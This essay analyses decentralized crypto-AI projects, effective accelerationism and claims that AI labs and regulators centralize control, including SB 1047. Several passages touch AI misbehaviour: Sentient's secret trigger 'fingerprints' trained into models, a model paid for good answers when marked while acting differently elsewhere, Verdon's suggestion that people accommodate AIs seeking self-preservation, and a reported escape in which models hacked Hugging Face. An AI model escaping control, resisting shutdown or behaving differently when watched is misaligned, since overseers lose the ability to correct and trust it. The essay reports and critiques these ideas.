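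Sentient began with a complaint similar to Goertzel's. In *OML*, the project's 2024 white paper, Cheng, Contente and colleagues object that a handful of people are racing to build AGI with little public oversight, while millions of developers have few chances to contribute. They also argue that once developers publish a model's weights, they can't charge for the model or stop anyone from using it dangerously.

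Their proposed solution is a model that is open, monetizable and loyal, or OML. People could download it and run it on their own machines, but it would work properly only with the owner's permission. Nobody has built the full version. The first version, OML 1.0, relies on catching people who break the rules:

1. A company that wants to offer the model to customers signs an agreement and puts down a deposit.
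2. It receives a copy that Sentient has trained to give particular answers to certain secret questions. These "fingerprints" differ from copy to copy.
3. The company must ask Sentient's platform for permission each time a customer uses the model.
4. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the company gives the secret answer but has no record of permission, it can lose its deposit.

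Each secret question works only once, because asking it reveals it. A model therefore needs many of them, and earlier methods could add at most about 100 without damaging it. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) reports a method that can add tens of thousands. In one test, about 4,000 of the questions still worked after further training, compared with fewer than 100 with a more common method.

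This may be a practical way to collect fees from businesses. It does little about the dangerous uses that Cheng and colleagues mention, because inspectors will never encounter a copy that a criminal runs privately. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 detects violations afterwards and does not prevent them.

Sentient's plan also shows that "AI nobody can own" is a poor description of what many of these projects want. *OML and the Sentient Protocol* defines a loyal model as one that locks itself against uses that conflict with the owner's values. Sentient wants a community to be the owner instead of a company, but that owner would have more power over a downloaded model than Meta has over a copy of Llama. In OML 1.0, Sentient's own platform grants the permissions.

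Sentient's token, SENT, is supposed to give the community a share in the project's earnings. CoinDesk lists four uses. Customers pay in SENT for models, agents and data. Holders can stake it on the ones they consider useful and receive part of the revenue. The network hands out new SENT as rewards, and people who stake SENT can vote on how it distributes them.

### NEAR, Venice and control over one's own conversations

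NEAR's founder, Illia Polosukhin, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while at Google. In *User-Owned AI is NEAR*, Polosukhin (2024) warned against a world controlled by a few "mega-corporations" and complained that closed, profit-seeking companies were doing almost all AI development.

His company, NEAR AI, describes the harm in more everyday terms, saying that individuals now have to give up their secrets to become more productive, businesses take risks with sensitive data, and governments come to depend on foreign suppliers. Its remedy is a network of computers with special hardware that hides data even from the people who run the machines. TWIML AI's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin* explains that this hardware can protect a company's secret model weights as well as a customer's questions. "User-owned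 AI" can therefore mean that users control their data but not the model, as happened when NEAR AI began selling private access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Holders of the NEAR token can use it to pay transaction fees on the blockchain and stake it to help keep the blockchain secure, but it gives them no share in those models.

Venice, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees launched in 2024, focuses more on censorship. Voorhees objects that the big AI companies decide which questions their models may answer and store people's conversations, which governments can demand. Venice keeps conversation histories on the user's device and offers open-weight models with few restrictions. It introduced a token, VVV, in January 2025. People who stake it get a share of Venice's computing capacity, so for a developer the token works a bit like a prepaid subscription that can rise or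 fall in value.

Neither argument depends on AGI, or on AI improving at all, so both are easier to defend than Goertzel's. A person can reasonably want private conversations without a view on superintelligence. But the arguments also support much less. Privacy from OpenAI doesn't require a token, and Venice is itself a company that chooses which models to offer and could close the service.

### Prime Intellect and Nous Research

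Two other startups put open training ahead of tokens. Prime Intellect, which organized the INTELLECT-1 training run across several continents, fears that only companies with giant data centres will be able to build advanced AI. It publishes its models and training software so that others can build on them, and it rents out computing power. Its early plans included shared ownership for people who contribute to a model, but INTELLECT-1 used computers donated by partners and did not need a tradable token.

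Nous Research is best known for Hermes, a family of open-weight models that it adapts from other developers' models. It objects to large companies deciding how everybody's AI should behave, and when it released Hermes 4 in August 2025, it advertised how rarely the model refused requests. It has also developed ways to train models across computers linked by ordinary internet connections, and its Psyche network uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate those computers. The blockchain records who is taking part and could later be used to pay them.

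Both companies got much of their early money from venture capitalists. Founders Fund led a $15 million investment in Prime Intellect in early 2025. A few weeks later the crypto investment firm Paradigm led a $50 million round in Nous, which reportedly valued the company's future tokens at $1 billion. These investments weaken the claim that open projects can't attract investors, although Paradigm presumably expected the tokens to be worth something. They also make some of the best-known work on decentralized training poor evidence that tokens can replace a company's capital.

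### What the projects make of misaligned AI

AI safety researchers worry most about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Crypto-AI projects range from taking this risk seriously to not mentioning it.

Goertzel makes the safety of his plan depend on seven conditions. The announcement of the ASI Alliance included little of this caution, and the dangers it described were monopoly, bias and the loss of accounts.

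Timo worries that "unstoppable cyber markets" could harm society, and presents decentralization as the solution. He argues that Bittensor will always follow the morals of whoever holds most of the stake, so an immoral minority can't get its way, and that the majority has a financial reason to act in ways the public accepts. He calls this "aligning AI from first principles".

This argument has several problems. Stake measures money, so a few rich holders could form the moral majority. Holders have a financial reason to prevent bad behaviour only when it lowers the token's price. More importantly, validators mark only the answers they see, so the network could pay a misaligned model well for giving excellent answers when marked, even if it behaved differently elsewhere. Timo also looks forward to Bittensor's managers giving up their special powers over the blockchain, so that it becomes "virtually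 unstoppable", like Bitcoin. If the holders had misjudged a dangerous system, the mistake would then be very hard to correct.

Sentient also argues for community control, but mainly as a way to decide whose values a model should have. Oh and colleagues describe the alignment work of big AI companies as a form of censorship, because a few employees decide what the model should believe. They want each community to train a model on its own values. Their first example, Dobby, is a version of Meta's Llama that they trained to favour personal freedom, libertarian ideas and cryptocurrency. Its training data included material from Sentient's white paper, so it isn't clear how much of Dobby's outlook came from a community rather than the company.

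So far, Sentient's methods protect the owner's claim to payment better than they protect the model's values. Dobby shows that a group can give a model a political outlook and make the model hard to argue out of it, but not that anyone can make a far more capable system reliably keep the values its trainers wanted. Oh and colleagues themselves write that further training can easily break a model's alignment. Fingerprints last longer because an attacker doesn't know which ones to remove.

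Rao's white paper deals at length with dishonest participants who try to earn more tokens than they deserve, but it doesn't discuss misaligned AI. NEAR AI's mission statement and Venice's case for private, uncensored AI likewise focus on human threats, in their case what companies and governments might do to users. That focus is sensible for a chatbot or a privacy service, but omitting misalignment is a serious gap when a project says it is building superintelligence.

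### Founders who profit when people believe them

Crypto-AI projects usually reserve some tokens for founders and early investors. If the public believes that AI must be decentralized, the tokens are likely to rise in price, and these holders can become rich even if the network never builds anything close to AGI. The wider crypto industry has given buyers good reason to be suspicious. Silbert acknowledged to Fortune that AI and tokens had both attracted hucksters, and said his company was playing down the crypto side because "blockchain scares people away".

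The projects reply that incentives are central to their design because strangers can't be expected to run expensive computers for free, and that a founder who owns tokens does well only if other people want them. Timo adds that anyone can earn a share of Bittensor by contributing to it, whereas outsiders have no comparable way to earn a share of a closed lab. Executives at frontier labs also own stock that rises when people believe their claims about AI.

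This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but tokens make the conflict worse in one respect. A startup's founders normally wait years before they can sell shares to the public, and by then they have to publish accounts. A token can trade before there is a product, so its price may depend almost entirely on the story its founders tell. On Bittensor, a higher price for a subnet's token also brings the subnet more funding, whether or not its work has improved.

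Investors who promote the argument also have a financial interest in it. In July, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) described independent contributors as a third competitor that was closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Jake Brukhman founded CoinFund, a crypto investment firm that has backed both Prime Intellect and Pluralis. His investments don't make him wrong, but even the Decentralization Research Center, which is sympathetic to such projects, found no working decentralized alternative for training frontier models.

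## Effective accelerationism and the case for competition without central control

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has no network of its own to fund. Its founders started from physics rather than from complaints about big technology firms. They argued that life and civilization grow by trying many things at once, and concluded that no government or company should decide which AIs people may build. The movement also makes two ordinary political arguments, which are more convincing and don't depend on the physics. The first is that the market will favour AIs that serve people, and the second is that citizens need AI of their own to resist a state that has it.

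### The founding texts

An anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the response to the announcement as a mixture of praise, criticism and bafflement, with several people asking what the f*** e/acc was. Four accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, used that question as the title of a newsletter they published the same month.

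In December 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, read the newsletter's four goals to Verdon, the Canadian physicist behind the Beff Jezos account. The founders wanted humanity to harness more energy, at first mainly from nuclear fission; to adopt policies that favour economic growth and larger populations; to develop AGI; and to settle other planets and eventually other stars. None of these goals concerns who should control AGI. The movement treated progress more as destiny than as a political choice. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes an e/acc manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

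Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the movement's reasoning, including its case against central control, in a long list of points. Verdon wrote his share in the last two weeks of holiday before he founded Extropic, which designs a new kind of AI chip.

### From thermodynamics to free competition

The reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* goes roughly like this:

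1. When matter has a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, it tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are good at this and make copies of themselves, so life spreads. Evolution is a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence helps living things find more resources. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources too, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whichever organisms make the best use of them.
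4. All of these have to adapt when conditions change, and a population adapts faster when its members differ more.
5. No central authority can understand a complex society well enough to steer it, and authorities usually try to make their job easier by reducing variety.
6. People should therefore be free to experiment with new technologies, including AGI, and the market should discover what they are good for.

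The physics does less work here than it appears to. Verdon told Fridman that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". The exponential comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

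Here σ is the entropy the process produces, measured in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to happen as its exact reverse. But this compares a process only with its own reversal, not with a different future, so it can't show that a civilization that burns more energy is more likely than one that burns less. England's hypothesis is an attempt to predict when matter will organize itself to absorb more energy, which is far from a theory of companies and states.

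Thermodynamics is also a poor guide to how fast processes happen. Coal can release energy by reacting with oxygen, yet it can sit in the ground for 300 million years without reacting. Accelerationists therefore need another reason to think that faster is better.

The point about variety has a firmer basis. Jezos and bayeslord take it from the biologist Ronald Fisher, whose theorem links how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of an economy consists of companies growing at 2% a year and the other half of companies growing at 4%. The average growth rate starts at 3% and rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster companies take up a larger share. If the halves instead grow at 0% and 6%, the average still starts at 3% but rises nine times as fast.

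This is a reasonable argument for letting companies try different things, but "fitness" here means only growth, so a company that grows by selling addictive apps raises the average just as much as one that grows by curing diseases. The calculation also assumes that unsuccessful companies shrink without hurting the others, whereas people who fear AGI think that a single failure could kill everyone.

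In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of his podcast *Manifold*, the physicist Hsu suggested to Verdon that the people Verdon calls doomers would take all the variety they could get, provided that the risk of a disaster for humanity stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because the unpredictable extremes that people fear are also where the big innovations come from.

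Governments often make that trade. They forbid private laboratories to keep smallpox, and biotechnology companies still compete to invent drugs. Verdon is right that the trade can be a bad one, and many people who aren't accelerationists think excessive caution about nuclear power was a serious mistake. Such mistakes are a reason to examine each rule closely, but they don't show that every rule about dangerous AI will do more harm than good.

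### How much control can come from the top

The claim that planners know too little resembles Max More's argument for spontaneous order in the 1990s. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic piece in Turing Church, connects e/acc with the Extropians' mailing lists. Jezos and bayeslord add that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy. They think even total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, since a government would still have to reduce what it saw to a model simple enough for its officials to understand.

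They also worry that the people who control AI could be corrupted. Verdon explained this to Fridman with an analogy from quantum computing, his former field. Quantum bits are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over many of them so that damage to any one does little harm. He wanted power over AI to be spread out in the same way, because people "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". His example was OpenAI, where a few board members had dismissed Sam Altman the previous month and, in Verdon's view, nearly destroyed the company.

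This is a good argument against relying on one lab or one regulator, but Verdon's picture of a well-run system is a hierarchy. He told Fridman that in a company of 10,000 people, not even an AI chief executive could deal with reports from everyone. Programmers make decisions from hour to hour, their managers check on them every week, and the people above make broader decisions more slowly. A government that set a few general limits on AI and left the rest to companies would fit this picture quite well.

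Verdon has moved some way towards that view. In the interview, he told Hsu's colleague John Greer that he used to favour "pure decentralization" and now thinks a balance is important. Since little information reaches the top, he said, only a few simple instructions should come back down, as when the US Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and leaves everything else to businesses. He said some AI regulation might eventually be acceptable, but he preferred none for now because he thought all the current proposals were badly aimed and nobody yet understood the technology well enough.

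### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilizations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help the process along. Jezos and bayeslord make this leap when they go from describing the process to saying that one goal of e/acc is to accelerate it, and later when they speak of following the "will of the universe". Verdon made the same leap when he told Fridman that thermodynamic adaptation had produced us and that "that process is good and we should keep it going". He called this the core thesis of the movement.

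A reader of the newsletter answered with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, saying the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. He spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. The story works because his refusal would be wrong even if everything he said about nitrogen were true, and even though a tumour is good at capturing energy and copying itself.

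Verdon's main reply is that every living thing, culture and idea competes to survive. Those that don't adapt disappear, he told Hsu, so people must "accelerate or die". He thinks pleasure and pain are just the body's rough estimates of its chances of survival, so a serious morality should aim at survival itself, which physicists can measure through the energy a civilization captures. He prefers to measure this on the Kardashev scale. A Type I civilization uses as much power as the sunlight that reaches its planet, a Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses that of a galaxy. Humanity would have to use nearly ten thousand times as much power as it does now to reach Type I.

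Persistence may explain why the creatures that are still around care about surviving, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to care about anything else. Verdon himself cares about something else. When Hsu asked him to describe his nightmare, he described a world government with a single AI that manipulates the whole population, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". He did add that such a world would stagnate and might fail to stop an asteroid. But a dictatorship that wanted to survive would have good reason to build asteroid defences, and I doubt that many people would stop objecting to it once it had.

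<br>

He gave Fridman a better answer almost in passing: a larger civilization can support many more people, and we owe it to them to make their lives possible. This is a familiar kind of moral argument that doesn't need thermodynamics, and many effective altruists would accept it.

The energy standard also doesn't directly support decentralization, because an empire with one AI could in principle capture more sunlight than a thousand competing companies. In e/acc's physics, competition is good only because it is supposed to produce more growth, so if central control produced more, it would be better by the same standard.

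It is also unclear why an unstoppable process would need a movement. Verdon's explanation is "hyperstition", the idea that a belief about the future can help bring that future about. He thinks optimists build things and so make their optimism come true, while people who dwell on AI catastrophe make one more likely. This is how some beliefs work, such as a fear that a bank will fail, but engineers who imagine how a bridge might collapse usually build safer bridges.

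### Andreessen's manifesto

The most widely read statement of e/acc is the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which mostly leaves out the physics. Andreessen listed @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord first among his "patron saints". He relied on economists, above all Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Andreessen concluded that central planners know nothing useful and that "centralization will starve you to death".

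He called the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he credited to the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, cheaper goods leave people with more to spend, which creates demand for new goods, and better ideas keep replacing worse ones. He argued that intelligence and energy drive this process, so he wanted as much of both as possible.

Andreessen's most quoted claim is that slowing AI down will cause deaths, because AI could prevent many deaths from car crashes, pandemics and disease. He called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". The harm from delay is real, and people who propose a pause ought to count it. But Andreessen counts only the lives that AI might save. Someone who thinks AGI has even a small chance of killing everyone can use the same reasoning to conclude that delay saves lives. The argument also supports speed rather than decentralization,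 since a cure for cancer would help patients just as much if it came from a monopoly.

Andreessen listed monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among his enemies, and in an essay that June he had accused some companies of supporting AI regulation to keep out competitors. He also listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", but wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He described his philosophy as neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and a document that names socialism and central planning as enemies does seem political.

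Andreessen also stands to gain, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, argues that e/acc puts a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's usual impulses. That fairly describes some of its supporters, but it doesn't settle whether Hayek's point applies to AI. I think it applies well to the question of what people should use AI for, which depends on knowledge scattered among millions of users. It applies less well to whether a particular model can help somebody make a pathogen, because a small team of specialists can learn more about that than market competition can reveal.

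### Will the market choose AIs that serve people?

Verdon thinks safety matters. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, because companies would then refuse to buy unreliable systems and developers would have to make ones that do what their customers want. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that suited them.

Fridman tested this on four proposals from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers:

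- independent auditors should have access to AI labs
- companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety
- labs should have to adopt safety measures when they find dangerous capabilities
- companies should be liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented

Verdon thought the budget share was arbitrary, and expected auditing firms to appear without a law because customers would want independent tests. He mainly objected to big companies and the government growing so close that they formed an AI cartel. He and the researchers agreed about liability and largely agreed that outsiders should test the models, but they disagreed about whether giving testers access should be mandatory.

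His mechanism should work quite well for faults that customers notice and that harm them directly. A company will stop using a coding assistant that deletes its files. But customers have much less reason to care about harm to other people, and a fraudster may be happy with an AI that helps him commit fraud. Liability helps with this, but it requires courts and laws, which are forms of central authority. It also stops working when the damage far exceeds what the liable company owns, so it is weakest for the disasters that worry safety researchers most.

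Fridman raised a deeper objection from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but thinks natural selection will favour AIs over people. Verdon replied that people currently do the selecting, because they run only useful AIs, and that it wasn't clear that AIs alone would beat people working with AIs. His point about selection holds as long as people keep making the choices, but competition gives companies a reason to hand more of them to AIs, since a company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

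Verdon's own physics makes this worry more serious. If the universe favours whatever is best at persisting, an AI that can keep itself running should eventually have an advantage over one that lets people switch it off. Verdon accepted part of this when he spoke to Hsu. He said that today's AIs have little interest in self-preservation, but that this could change, and then people who want to unplug them might provoke a war. He hoped to avoid this by aligning the interests of people and machines in both directions, which would require people to accommodate AIs that want to survive rather than breed them to be obedient, as they have dogs.

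### A "Second Amendment for AI"

Verdon thinks people need a right to AI similar to the right to keep and bear arms under the US Constitution's Second Amendment, which many Americans value as a defence against tyranny. He discussed the idea in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2024 interview that describes his company's aim as making AGI arrive quickly and keeping it beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

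In the *Manifold* interview, Verdon argued more fully that an organization with far more capable AI than everyone else could model other people's thinking well enough to control them. It could get their consent to almost anything, he said, and elections would continue but mean little. He wanted to extend the First Amendment to "synthetic speech", so that nobody could dictate what AIs may say, and to add a right to own the hardware that AI needs. He thought the gap between citizens and the most powerful organizations should be much smaller, though not everyone had to have a supercomputer in the basement. He hoped each person would eventually own an AI that learns from them and works as an extension of their mind.

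I think this is e/acc's best argument for decentralization. It depends only on governments sometimes abusing their power, and there is plenty of historical evidence that they do. It also explains why a free person might want open weights even if a closed model were cheaper and better. A company can change a closed model without telling its users, and Verdon accused Anthropic of having recently done this to make its Fable model give worse help with machine learning.

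However, a constitutional right mostly restrains the government. It could stop Congress from banning private ownership of AI chips, but it couldn't make the chips affordable. Verdon told Fridman in 2023 that hardware was a dangerous point of centralization. He named Nvidia, which dominated AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer; and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those companies mostly reached their positions by being better than their competitors, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels".

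Verdon's remedy is a more efficient chip. He told Lei Huang, another of the *Manifold* interviewers, that Extropic's design would deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If it does, ordinary people could run much stronger AI at home. Verdon would presumably also make a lot of money, and he admitted to being biased on the subject. But more efficient chips would help large organizations too, and a government with a million of them would still have far more computing power than a citizen with one.

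Even against a stronger opponent, a personal AI could help its owner spot propaganda, protect private messages and understand the law, since none of these tasks requires the computing power of a data centre. However, a right to personal AI would also protect people who want to use it for attacks. Verdon argues that better AI will strengthen everyone's defences, and he rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons because those weapons can only destroy. Vitalik Buterin is less confident that defence will keep up by itself, and he debated Verdon about steering AI progress in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

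### Memes, "doomers" and "decels"

Most people encountered these arguments as jokes on Twitter, now X, rather than in long interviews. Verdon told Fridman that the founders hid serious ideas inside memes because "It's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog". They called their opponents "doomers", or "decels" for people who want to decelerate. In one post, Beff Jezos announced that the movement was building a conduit for the "thermodynamic god" that created us. In another, quoted by Mother Jones, he called charity a waste because a charity doesn't grow by itself as a corporation does.

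Verdon exaggerated deliberately. He told Greer on *Manifold* that the platform's algorithm rewarded furious disagreement as much as agreement, so opinions clustered at two extremes. He decided to occupy the extreme opposite to AI safety, despite his more moderate views, and used Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". A careful post took a long time to write and few people read it, whereas he could send a hundred short ones in a day.

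Joining took little more than adding "e/acc" to a profile name, which Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, both did. It didn't require an opinion about entropy, which must have helped the label spread. By December 2023 the Beff Jezos account had about 50,000 followers, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was publicly warning against the movement's attitude to AI.

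That month Forbes revealed that Verdon ran the account, after comparing recordings of his voice with recordings of Beff Jezos. He confirmed it after reporters contacted his investors. Forbes said his identity was a matter of public interest. Verdon objected that anonymity had let people judge his ideas without regard to his status, and had protected him while he criticized powerful companies. Both of his objections have some force, but his readers had good reason to want to know that a leading opponent of AI regulation was starting an AI hardware company.

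Verdon believes the campaign worked. "We won, right? At least for now," he told Greer, referring to the light regulation of AI in the United States. He probably made it easier for people in the industry to oppose AI regulation publicly. It is much harder to tell whether he changed policy, since business lobbying, competition with China and Donald Trump's election also made strict regulation less likely.

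The joking style also hurt the argument. In interviews, Verdon supports liability, admits that some central control is useful and talks politely with his opponents. Jokes about "decels" leave out nearly all of this, and the label covers people who want to bomb data centres as well as people who want the liability rules Verdon himself favours. Because the founders cultivated doubt about whether they were serious, critics can't easily tell which statements to answer.

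### Does e/acc accept human replacement?

The most serious accusation against e/acc is that its followers would be content for machines to replace humanity. The founding texts contain good evidence for this. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...". They described some members, including Jezos himself, as "post-humanists", and expected intelligence to need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. They compared the wish to keep humans at the centre of the future with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

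However, anyone who accuses the whole movement of wanting human extinction is ignoring a large part of it. The first newsletter listed human flourishing among its goals. When Fridman asked Verdon whether AI would replace people, he said the most likely future was one "where humans augment themselves with AI", alongside other AIs with no connection to biology. Andreessen was much more emphatic, writing that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and hoping for a population of 50 billion or more.

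Verdon's position in 2026 is more ambiguous. Hsu asked what he would say to someone who doesn't care how wonderful the machines are if humans disappear. Verdon said he understood the feeling, which he attributed to evolution, but thought people should take a more impartial view of all the forms of life competing for the future. He expected some people to stay biological, some to redesign their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to go their own way. He said he was "at peace with all these paths happening". He also hoped for a "symbiotic outcome" and said AI could help people live longer and become more intelligent.

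Verdon doesn't set out to replace humanity, and he can say he hopes humans will keep up with machines, but his philosophy gives him little reason to object if machines replace them. If the value of a civilization lies in how long it persists and how much energy it captures, then a galaxy full of machines is better than an Earth full of people.

Jezos and bayeslord dismissed the fear that intelligent machines would be "zombies" with no inner life by claiming that conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage. They gave no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether it is true. If it is false, competition could fill the universe with machines that experience nothing, and even post-humanists would lose what they wanted to preserve.

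Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that the movement puts a technological imperative above human dignity and presents the result as inevitable. Verdon would answer that he is the one resisting authoritarians, but people can lose control of their future without a dictator if competition forces them to accept changes that hardly any of them would have chosen.

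Effective altruists differ less from e/acc on this subject than either side admits. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig, that their visions of the future are almost identical. Many effective altruists also hope that intelligent life will spread through space, and some would be happy for much of it to be digital. But they mostly want to find out first whether the machines would have lives worth living and would treat humans well, while Verdon is willing to leave the outcome to competition.

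## The charge that labs and regulators are centralizing AI

Guillaume Verdon's fear of an AI cartel has spread well beyond e/acc. Investors, open-source developers, officials in the Trump administration and some writers on the left accuse the frontier labs, or the people who want to regulate them, of putting AI under the control of a few companies and governments. The accusation usually combines four claims, which need different evidence:

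- **Safety rules are regulatory capture.** Tests and paperwork cost a small company about as much as a large one, so strict rules protect the companies that can afford them.
- **Compute thresholds and liability would end open weights.** A developer can't supervise the copies that strangers make of its model. If the law makes the developer answer for those copies, it will stop publishing.
- **Warnings of catastrophe are a pretext for monopoly.** The labs go on building what they call dangerous, and the rules they propose would leave them among the few allowed to build it.
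- **A few closed providers give governments a single switch.** If a model runs only on one company's servers, an official can take it away from everyone by ordering that company to turn it off.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A law could leave open-weight models unrestricted and still favour big companies, and a lab could sincerely fear its own product while profiting from the rules it asks for.

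### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the capture claim in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983 after the American campaigns against alcohol. Baptists wanted a ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers wanted one because it would send them customers. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved companies from startups and open-source competitors. He wrote that "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win", because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

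At a Senate hearing three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had asked for a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. In a memo leaked less than two weeks before the hearing, a Google engineer had warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. Together, the memo and Altman's request made it easy to conclude that OpenAI wanted the government to stop competitors it couldn't beat.

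Altman told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back small companies, open-source models or researchers working on a smaller scale. His proposal left unclear whether they would, because that depended on where the agency set the threshold for regulation and whether it later changed it.

Andreessen's evidence that bootleggers win was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers meant it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the biggest banks had already grown by buying failing rivals during the 2008 crisis, and he doesn't consider how large they would be without the law. The law's later history is more useful. Medium-sized banks complained that its heavier rules cost them too much, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which most of those rules applied automatically from $50 billion in assets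 to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed five years later. Fixed costs do hurt smaller firms. An exemption can solve that problem, but it can also let a dangerous firm escape the rules.

The theory also concerns only who gains from a rule. Andreessen accepts that bootleggers can exploit Baptists who are right, and that attacking people's motives isn't enough. He therefore needs another argument for his conclusion that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and so can't decide to kill anyone. He agrees that criminals and terrorists will use it, but thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI are the right response.

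The argument about goals has become less convincing. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The effect on Hugging Face was much the same whether or not the models "wanted" to do this.

### SB 1047 and open weights

California's legislators had to define the threshold that Altman had left vague. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final text, the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) and cost more than $100 million in computing. Because both conditions had to hold, cheaper computing alone would not have brought startups under the bill.

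Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to keep a model from helping cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. If they failed and somebody got hurt, the state's attorney general could have sued.

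The rules on altered copies gave the strongest grounds for fearing harm to open weights. A company that adapted someone else's covered model took over responsibility for it only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. If Meta published a covered model, a stranger could spend $50,000 removing its safeguards and then use it in an attack. Meta could neither watch the stranger nor recall the copy. A court would ask whether Meta had taken reasonable care before publishing, but nobody knew what reasonable care meant for open weights, so a cautious lawyer might well have told Meta to keep the model private.

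Startups could also have suffered from a law that didn't apply to them. Most of them can't afford to train a large model, so they build on models that richer companies give away. If those companies stopped releasing them, the exemption would do little to help startups.

This is a good argument that SB 1047 would have discouraged some frontier releases, but not that it would have ended open weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest prominent open-weight model during the debate, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The duty to shut a model down didn't extend to copies outside the developer's control. A future open model that could help someone kill thousands of people is a harder case. If reasonable care means not publishing that model, a law that deters publication is working as intended. People who object have to argue either that such a model won't exist or that the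 benefits of publishing it would outweigh the deaths.

US federal policy was also friendlier to open weights than the accusation suggests. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict their release for the time being. The Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on the weights of advanced models exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration dropped those controls a few months later.

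### Which companies backed which rules

Most big AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if safety rules favor big companies. Y Combinator, Andreessen's firm and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that leaving the state wouldn't exempt companies, because the bill applied to any company doing business there.

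The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, who ran a competing lab, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who had no lab to protect. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

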